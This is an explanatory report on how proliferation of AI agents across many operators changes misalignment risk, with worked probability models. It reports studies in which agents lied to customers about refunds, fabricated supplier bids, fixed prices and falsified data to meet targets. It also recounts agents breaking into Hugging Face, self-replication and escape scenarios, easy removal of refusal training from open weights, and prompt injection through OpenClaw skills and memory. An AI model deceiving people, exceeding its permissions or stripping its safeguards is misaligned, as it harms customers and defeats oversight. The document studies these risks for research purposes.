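# Large populations of misaligned AI agents built by many actors: how proliferation changes the risk

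## What is the worry about many misaligned agents built by many actors?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Firms, governments, hobbyists and criminals can all run agents. Some of these agents will be misaligned, which means they will pursue goals, or use means, that their owners or the people they affect would reject. The worry is that there will be many agents with many different owners, and that nobody will be able to watch or correct them all. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which no person or institution can reliably correct or stop an AI system. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI has instead concerned one very capable system and the company that built it.

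### An everyday case

Suppose an online shop wants to spend less on refunds. It rents access to a language model, connects it to the shop's order records and refund system, and tells the agent to answer complaints and keep money in the business. When a customer who is entitled to a refund complains, the agent falsely tells her that the shop has a rule against refunding opened packages.

The company that trained the model is the developer. The shop is the operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent, whoever trained the model behind it. The shop did not ask for a lie and may never learn of it, but the agent is misaligned because the customer would plainly reject what it did. Whether an agent counts as aligned depends on whose intentions, values or norms it is compared with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, allows these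 to be the developer's, the user's, a community's or those of society as a whole. An agent that cheats customers as its owner wished is therefore aligned with the owner but with no one else.

Suppose instead that the shop had used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer would lose the controls it has over a rented model. It could not see the shop's traffic, correct the fault for all its customers or cut the shop off, and it might not know that the shop exists.

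*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in customer-service disputes across eight fields, from airline refunds to debt collection. To exclude honest mistakes, the researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was due and scored only the cases it got right. They then gave the model a private business goal that never mentioned lying and let it talk to a simulated customer. The models lied in about a quarter of cases on average, but the rates varied widely. GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases and the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B in about half. A shop owner choosing between these models would probably not know that her choice affects how often the agent lies to her customers.

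The customers were simulated and every dispute had a yes-or-no answer, so the one-quarter figure is not an estimate for real shops. A model that scores well in one setting may also be dishonest in another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model from the same developer as Opus 4.8, made record profits while fabricating supplier bids in a simulated vending-machine business run by the testing company Andon Labs.

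### Four quantities behind "many agents"

The phrase "many agents" can refer to the number of copies running, the number of operators, the number of distinct underlying models, or the number of operators who take no precautions. These numbers can vary independently. For example, one laboratory could run 10,000 copies of its own model, or 10,000 small firms could run one agent each.

| | One laboratory | 10,000 small firms |
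|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Operators | 1 | 10,000 |
| Distinct underlying models | 1 | anywhere from 1 to 10,000 |
| Operators taking no precautions | 0 or 1 | unknown; 200 if 2% take none |

In the laboratory, the outcome depends on the competence of one organisation. The copies can pass work and messages to one another, and they can go wrong together, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The laboratory does have logs, specialists and the authority to shut everything down with one decision. At the small firms, a single failure usually matters little, since one bad refund agent costs some customers some money. But 10,000 separate decisions have to go right, many of the people making them know little about AI, and nobody has a list of who they are.

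The number of distinct models changes the pattern of failure even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 1% chance of carrying a hidden flaw that some event, such as a change in tax law, will trigger. If all 10,000 agents run on one model, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all of them fail on the same day. If they run on 10,000 unrelated models, about 100 fail almost every time, give or take 10 or 20. Both cases average 100 failures, but using many models replaces a rare disaster with a steady nuisance that courts, insurers and repair crews can learn to handle.

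Agents built by different firms are less independent than the number of firms suggests. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that an alignment failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared blind spots as a risk wherever agents have a base model, training heritage or even a prompt in common. Agents run by many operators can therefore fail at the same time, as a single laboratory's agents can, but no one operator can shut them all down. A developer that hosts the model can repair it for everyone at once, while downloaded copies stay unrepaired until each operator installs the fix.

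The index covers well-known products that work off the shelf, so it misses the hobbyist who connects an open-weight model to a bank account. The number of operators who take no precautions is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Even among prominent products, Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30, and no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill. These gaps are weak evidence of poor testing, since a company may test carefully and publish nothing, but they often leave a shop with little safety information when it chooses an agent.

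### Misuse, carelessness and agents without an operator

Deliberate misuse means that somebody uses an agent to cause harm on purpose. The agent may be perfectly obedient, and the culprit need not be its operator. *How are AI agents used?* mentions criminals who manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In such a case, the operator may be among the victims.

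Careless deployment happens when an operator wants something ordinary, such as more revenue, and does not check how the agent gets it. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran 20 commercial models in a simulated vending-machine business and told them to maximise profit, without ordering or forbidding misconduct. Agents refused refunds on invented grounds and fixed prices with their competitors (Harvard Gazette, *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 2026). Soltes asked whether responsibility lies with the company that deployed the system, the firm that made the model or the manager who chose to use it. He thought the manager was the most straightforward answer, but a manager who has to check every decision loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

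The refund lie is misuse if the shop ordered it and carelessness if the shop only set a target. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* tested both cases and found that an explicit order to deny the refund and give a false explanation raised the average rate of lying from about a quarter to about 69%. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found the reverse in some agents, which falsified data more readily to meet a performance target than on a direct order. Its explanation is that an order to falsify triggers the model's training to refuse, while a target makes the same act look like the solution to a business problem. In both studies, a target alone was enough to produce deception, so a population of agents can do a good deal of harm even if none of their owners mean to cause it.

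An agent without an operator keeps running although nobody directs it or is responsible for it. Its owner may have gone bankrupt, or forgotten about a server still billed to a company account. In a more alarming version, an AI system self-replicates by installing and starting a working copy of itself on another machine.

A remedy that works against one kind of actor may not work against another. The threat of a lawsuit may change the behavior of a careless firm that has assets to lose, but it does little to deter a criminal gang abroad, and when an agent has no owner, there is nobody to sue.

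In practice, one situation can turn into another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the causes of catastrophe into intentional, structural (competitive pressure), accidental and internal (the difficulty of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers). Its malicious use category includes the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents, which begins as misuse and ends with agents that nobody runs. The paper also describes a well-meaning research team that publishes a model with biological skills to speed up medicine, and someone else then uses the model to develop weapons.

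### From one system to many

For years the standard picture was one developer losing control of one system. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training, copies itself beyond its developer's control and releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, summarises the example in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most alignment methods, including training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, also assume a single powerful system whose developer can test and fix it before release.

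Some writers considered the prospect of many AI systems, and at first they often found it reassuring. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) proposed having several AIs check and balance one another, because an aberrant system seemed more likely to emerge if there were only one.

In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), Asya Bergal asked what follows if a very large number of people can build a dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. The title echoes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that humanity may one day invent something so destructive and so easy to make that civilisation falls by default.

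She gave four conditions that would make the scenario particularly likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Otherwise the careful would finish at about the same time as the careless.
- Progress depends on software more than on computing power. An idea spreads in a way that a warehouse of chips cannot.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be the more straightforward extension of existing techniques.
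- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extorting researchers to get it. No careful leader then keeps much of a lead.

Bergal was extrapolating from the machine learning of her day. Large organisations made most of the advances, but smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Norms of openness helped knowledge spread, and a laboratory that became secretive risked losing recruits. She added a related scenario in which safe AGI comes first but doesn't have enough of a defensive advantage to protect people from the unsafe systems that follow. She was unsure whether any of this was a distinct or neglected class of risk, but she was more confident that AGI would be much more likely to lead to existential catastrophe if more than a small number of well-resourced actors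 could create it.

One commenter on Bergal's post thought the scenario unlikely because a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, one of them probably will, and things will then get much better or much worse very quickly. Another replied that if the average actor able to build unaligned AGI had only a 1% chance of doing so, there would be about 100 such actors by the time the first unaligned AGI appeared.

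A third reader described one system that costs $10 billion to deploy, 100 slightly weaker ones at $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, and the reader expected the many lesser systems together to outweigh the few best. The reader added that this might not hold if running a model is cheap compared with creating it, because there would then be many copies of the best system, and what matters would be who uses them. The agent products of 2025, nearly all built on three model families, look much more like this second case. Access to such models also loosens Bergal's first requirement, because a person who can rent or download a capable model does not need to be able to build one.

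Those readers also disagreed about whether copies of one system count as many agents. One expected copies to coordinate so well, even without knowing of each other, that they would in effect be one agent. The reply was that developers can set copies against each other, as they do when training models through debate, and that customers will pay only for a system that works for them.

### The central dispute

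One side expects the number of careless or hostile operators to rise as access spreads, because laws, training and good products can make most operators careful, but not all. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent predicted that "we're just going to lose track/control of the complex system" formed by millions of agents. Another worried less about a sudden leap by the first AGI than about many agents working together faster than people can follow. Tomašev and colleagues add that general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents that trade skills, with no clear moment of arrival and no single developer in a position to notice it.

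The other side holds that many limited systems keep each other in check, and that the greater danger is a few actors controlling the strongest ones. The 2019 proposal for mutually checking AIs drew on work by the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by using more of them than strictly necessary. Barak thinks a future controlled by an AI, or by a small unelected group, would be bad even if people were well off, so he wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own. He also thinks that today's models fail in ways related to their task and do not pursue hidden agendas, which would let one model police another without the two colluding. He favours narrow restrictions against measurable risks, and expects neither full control nor full distribution to end well.

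Von Neumann's method needs parts that fail separately, and agents built on the same few models may fail together. Concentrating AI among a few developers also has a weakness, since the safeguard is then only as good as those developers. Both sides accept that some operators will be careless. They disagree about how much damage a careless operator can do before somebody else's system stops it, and about how much power anyone would need to prevent that damage.

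## Who can run capable agents today, and what does it cost?

Anyone with a payment card can rent one of the best AI models and connect it to a mailbox or a refund system, although the developer can later close the account. People who don't want to depend on the developer can download an open-weight model instead, and the best of these match what the leading developers were selling about three months ago. Both routes are getting cheaper, so each year more people and firms can afford to run agents.

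### The price of a task

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

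Suppose an agent completes a job for $10 today. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the same job would cost about 77 cents in one year and 6 cents in two. An operator who spends $1,000 a month could run 100 such jobs a month now, 1,300 a month next year and almost 17,000 a month the year after.

The 13-fold figure is an average, and costs fall more slowly as a capability ages. The cost of a given level of performance drops about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but only about 4.7-fold a year two years later. If AI has already been able to do the $10 job for two years, the job will still cost about $2 next year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competition removes it. Costs also fall more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) than for mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

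Two readers of the article doubted that the trend reflects the full cost of AI. One asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering AI companies' losses, since prices could stop falling when investors are no longer willing to do so. The other pointed out that finished work costs more than the model's answers, because it also includes failed attempts, automatic checks and the time of the person who approves the result. This reader expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. That is probably right for a firm that checks the work. But as the model's share of the cost shrinks, checking becomes most of what a careful operator pays for, so an operator who skips it saves a larger share of the total.

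### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) and appearing in an open-weight one. Raschka (2026) measured it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by scoring models on a common index, then counting the days since a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first reached the open-weight model's score.

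On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. At its release on 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Other major open-weight releases since 2024 show no clear trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

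How far open models lag behind the frontier depends heavily on the benchmark. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend line of one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin then repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had barely changed over time. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the average lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than the three months Epoch AI had estimated in October 2025.

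Two groups have separately measured models' hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and several long simulated attacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch's index limited to cybersecurity.

| What the researchers measured | When | Lag |
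|---|---|---|
| General ability, one index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | from January 2026, published in May | 4 months on average |
| Average of 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| Hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap in hacking has narrowed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

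Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models did poorly even on those. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the true frontier longer than 93 days.

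Other evidence points the opposite way. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, as a determined operator would. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark suits a particular era and that no single set can compare models over several years. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Yet by Raschka's count, R1's lag behind the frontier differed from Kimi K3's by only about a month.

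The lag in days therefore matters less than what a model a few months behind can do. Such models have long been capable enough to cause some harms. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, often lied to simulated customers.

### What hardware does a strong model need?

A model's parameters normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses only about 55 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in memory. They take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or 550 if compressed to half a byte each, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A high-end graphics card for a home computer holds about 32 gigabytes. Running Ergo at a useful speed takes a server with several data-centre chips, which a medium-sized company can afford but most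 hobbyists can't.

Smaller models need much less hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that still holds, a good gaming computer can now run a model that scores about as well as the frontier models of late 2025.

Most operators need no hardware of their own, because hosting companies rent out open-weight models by the token. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

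The savings can be large. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is not a full substitute for Opus 4.5, because it did much worse on the long simulated attacks. It also often lied to customers in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, and a shop that chooses its refund agent on price could easily end up using it.

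Closed models are getting cheaper too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a commercial threat than they seem because the leading developers keep cutting the cost of any given level of performance. If he is right, more operators will stay with developers who can monitor them and close their accounts.

### Why safeguards do not bind someone with the weights

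To protect a rented model, a developer trains it to refuse certain requests, which changes the model's parameters. The developer also runs classifiers, which are separate programs that screen customers' requests and the model's outputs. Its staff look for signs of misuse in the traffic and ban the accounts responsible.

Except for the model's refusals, a developer's safeguards run on its own servers, so a person who downloads the weights doesn't get them. A hosting company can add its own screening and bans, but an operator who dislikes them can move to another host or to a private machine.

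Downloaded models come with their refusal training, but anyone who has a copy can change any of its parameters. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone with the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) estimate that reversing it in Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committees also report that an American developer found this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

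The committees' chairmen give that price in a foreword, without a test to support it. AISI's tests of recent open-weight models suggest that some attackers may need to spend less, because safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past the refusals.

A small group can also afford the attack itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Attackers are already using such models. The committees cite public reports that whoever breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 used a freely available Chinese security-testing tool that runs on a DeepSeek model.

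The ability to remove a model's refusals matters most for deliberate misuse. A careless shop owner has no reason to remove them, so her agent will still refuse to help with a cyberattack, but no developer is monitoring how it treats her customers.

Honest operators benefit from not depending on the developer. AISI points out that they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

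### OpenClaw

A model needs surrounding software to act as an agent, and that software is also free. OpenClaw, the best-known example, turns a language model into an assistant that can send messages, browse the web and run commands on its owner's computer. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) traces it to a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger in November 2025. The owner can use a rented model such as Claude or run an open-weight model on the same machine.

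Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw, because it runs on its owners' computers with no central server or customer list. Within weeks it had more than 179,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a bookmark, so many people who starred the project may never have installed it, and others can install it without starring it.

OpenClaw's security problems are easier to document. One flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker run commands on an owner's computer after a single click. The security company SecurityScorecard found more than 15,200 OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet because of a default setting. Some of these may have been experiments with no access to anything valuable, but this is still one of the few direct counts of operators who skipped a basic precaution, in this case by not changing the default.

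OpenClaw's users also share add-ons, called skills, through a public registry that held more than 5,700 of them in early 2026. Researchers who tested 131 threatening skills from the registry found critical weaknesses at several stages of the agent's work, including how it handles outside content and how it retrieves memories. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent stores what it has read, so a hostile instruction hidden in a web page or message can go on affecting its behaviour in later conversations, including those with other people. The paper also lists tracing an agent's actions as an unsolved problem.

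### Adoption by American companies

Large companies are also adopting open-weight models. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China reported on 20 November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. The committees attributed this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, and found no American open-weight alternative that competed on both price and performance.

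The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news summary of the findings, adds that an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. It also says that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba may therefore have had no customer record of one of the larger deployments of its model.

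Much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Buyers of that product may not know which model they are running. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face alone.

The committees are concerned about dependence on China and examine three companies as case studies, so their findings show that such use exists but not how common it is. The three companies are also unusually well equipped. They could give the committees briefings and internal evaluation records, which a 20-person firm using the same free model probably could not.

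### How many agents are there?

The closest thing to a national count of active agents comes from China. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) cites an industry estimate of 4.95 million active agents in 2026. Reaching 197 million by 2030 would require that number to multiply by about 2.5 each year.

Any count of AI agents depends on whether one agent means a product, an installed copy or a single running session. Registration counts are also unreliable. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registrations within three days of its launch, but security researchers traced these to about 17,000 human owners and showed that one agent could open hundreds of thousands of accounts.

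In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the world's AI chips could run, based on projected shipments of the memory those chips need. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They estimate that the hardware produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. They are unsure whether there will be enough demand to use this capacity.

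Counting agents would not show how many operators there are. China's 4.95 million agents could belong to millions of individuals or to a few thousand companies, and agents running on private machines may not appear in any count.

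## Does risk grow in step with the number of operators?

The claim that more operators mean more risk usually rests on a short formula. Suppose each of n operators has a probability p of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance that no operator fails that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If three developers run all the capable agents, and each developer has a 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. If 1,000 operators run the agents instead, and each is 20 times less likely to fail, at 0.1%, that chance rises to 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The figures here and in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

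With 2,000 operators, the chance of at least one failure in a year rises only to 86%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The expected number of failures grows in step with the number of operators, from one a year to two.

### How much harm each failure does

Suppose a developer's failure does 100 units of harm and an operator's does 1, because the developer runs stronger systems on a larger scale. Expected harm is the number of actors times the chance that each fails times the harm per failure. Three developers, each with a 2% chance of failing in a year, would cause 3 × 0.02 × 100 = 6 units of expected harm a year. A thousand operators, each with a 0.1% chance, would cause 1,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1 unit. The world with many operators would therefore have far more accidents but a sixth of the expected harm.

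Fairly small changes reverse this result. The operators do more expected harm than the developers if any one of the following is true:

- There are more than 6,000 of them.
- Each has more than a 0.6% chance of failing.
- Their average failure does more than 6 units of harm.
- More than about one in 20 of their failures is as bad as a developer's.

A sixfold rise in the number of operators is easy to imagine when the price of a given task falls about 13-fold a year.

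The comparison also assumes that the operators replace the developers. In practice the developers keep running their own agents alongside the operators' agents, so the harms add up to 7 units. Proliferation lowers the total only if it also makes the developers' failures rarer or less damaging, for instance because other people have systems that can resist them.

The average failure rate can also hide large differences between operators. Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 operators are careful and have a 0.01% chance of failing, while the other 20 take no precautions and have a 4.5% chance. The average is still about 0.1%, but the 20 careless operators account for about 90% of the expected failures. Adding another 20 careless operators would nearly double the expected number of failures, while adding another 1,000 careful ones would raise it by only about 10%.

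### When failures come together

The formula assumes that operators fail independently. Suppose all 1,000 run the same model and, in addition to their ordinary failures, there is a 1% chance each year that a shared fault makes them all fail. The chance of ten or more failures in a year then rises from about one in ten million to about 1%. Expected harm rises from 1 unit to about 11, which is more than the developers' 6, and the worst case, in which all 1,000 operators fail, is ten times as bad as a developer's failure.

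Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much a larger population helps when its errors are correlated. They split each agent's action into a part that corrects the system's current error and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² for a single agent, and the average correlation between agents' remainders is ρ, the variance of the average remainder across N agents is

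(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, because unrelated errors cancel out. The second doesn't contain N, so adding agents doesn't reduce it. When the researchers tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the second term was about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs, so the link with capability needs a larger test.

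The same researchers then let models trade in a simulated market. Prices tracked an asset's true value better as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In other runs, every model read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only models trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the wrong direction more often than not. Whether agreement between agents helps or does damage thus depends on whether their shared information is right. These runs were close to a worst case, since each used copies of one model and gave them all the same false commentary.

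A shared trigger can also lie outside the model. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that many agents use the same websites and code repositories, so something in one of these could make them all misbehave at once. He draws on the Hugging Face break-in, where agents also picked up behaviour from one another. His argument applies to any agents that react badly to the same situation, even if they have no secret long-term goal.

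### How few models lie underneath

Open-weight models offer more choice than the three closed families behind most prominent agent products, but most new adaptations of them build on the same family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69% of new adaptations on Hugging Face in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Of the research papers that used only one model family and chose an open-weight one, about half used Qwen, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

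These shares overstate how many operators one fault could reach. Qwen is a family of models, with 66 in the Qwen3 series alone, and a fault in one need not exist in the others. An adaptation may also go unused. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, not Qwen, led in January 2026, with 31% and 27% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand could count.

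But models from different companies also share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave ten sets of test questions to 38 models and counted how often each pair chose the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance, so 0 meant no more agreement than expected and 1 meant the maximum. They also measured how well a program could compress two models' writing together, since shared patterns make text easier to compress. The most similar pairs by this measure scored 0.167 for shared errors and the most different pairs 0.086, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess agreement but did not remove it. When they sorted pairs by the meaning of their answers instead, the two ends of the range scored almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). An operator who picks a second model because its advice sounds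 different may therefore gain very little independence.

Answering test questions is very different from handling refunds as an agent, but there is also some evidence about the choices models make. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were much more alike than people's even when nothing rewarded agreement. When the task was to choose differently from one another, people did far better than the models.

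### Does diversity help, or does it add untested systems?

In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran each of the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

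Diversity still helped, as the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 when three programs voted on each answer. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

Voting helps an operator who runs three systems and compares them, but a thousand shops do not vote on one another's refunds. Across a population, diversity helps only by reducing the number of operators each fault reaches. Suppose the 1,000 operators divide evenly among ten models, each with a separate 1% chance of a shared fault. Shared faults become more frequent but hit only 100 operators each, so expected harm stays at 10 units. If less testing raises each model's chance of a fault to 3%, expected harm triples to 30 units. Diversity is then worth having only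 if 1,000 failures on one day are much worse than ten separate episodes of 100. That is doubtful for refunds but more plausible for hospitals or payment systems, which need to fall back on each other.

An individual operator has little reason to switch to an unusual model, because it bears the risk of the model's flaws while the benefit of a more varied population goes mostly to others. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judgements would.

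Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of shared systems, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It mainly discusses hiring, where critics fear that one algorithm used by every firm would shut the same people out of all jobs. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is the same however many algorithms the firms use. This argument does not apply to accidents, because their number is not fixed. But they also argue that a fault in one widely used system may be easier to find and correct than faults scattered across many, which does apply to accidents. They also show that a single system combining several algorithms can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

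The case for using different models is strongest when one checks the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model writes, defends and tests a piece of software, it will tend to miss the same weakness at each stage. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family for this reason. An operator who follows that advice can still use the best-tested model for the main job.

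None of these correlations measures shared training alone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much agreement counts as excess depends on what one assumes independent models would do. If a question is hard for everybody, even unrelated models will get it wrong together. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures they found to an ambiguous specification, and a clearer specification might fix those more reliably than a new model would.

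### The unilateralist's curse

More actors can also mean more harm without any accident, even when all of them are careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an action that any member of a group can take alone and that affects everyone. Each member estimates its value to the common good and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if even one member mistakenly estimates its value as positive. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done earlier but had not.

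In their model, the action has a true value V*, and each person sees V* plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of N people does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. When V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts wrongly is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

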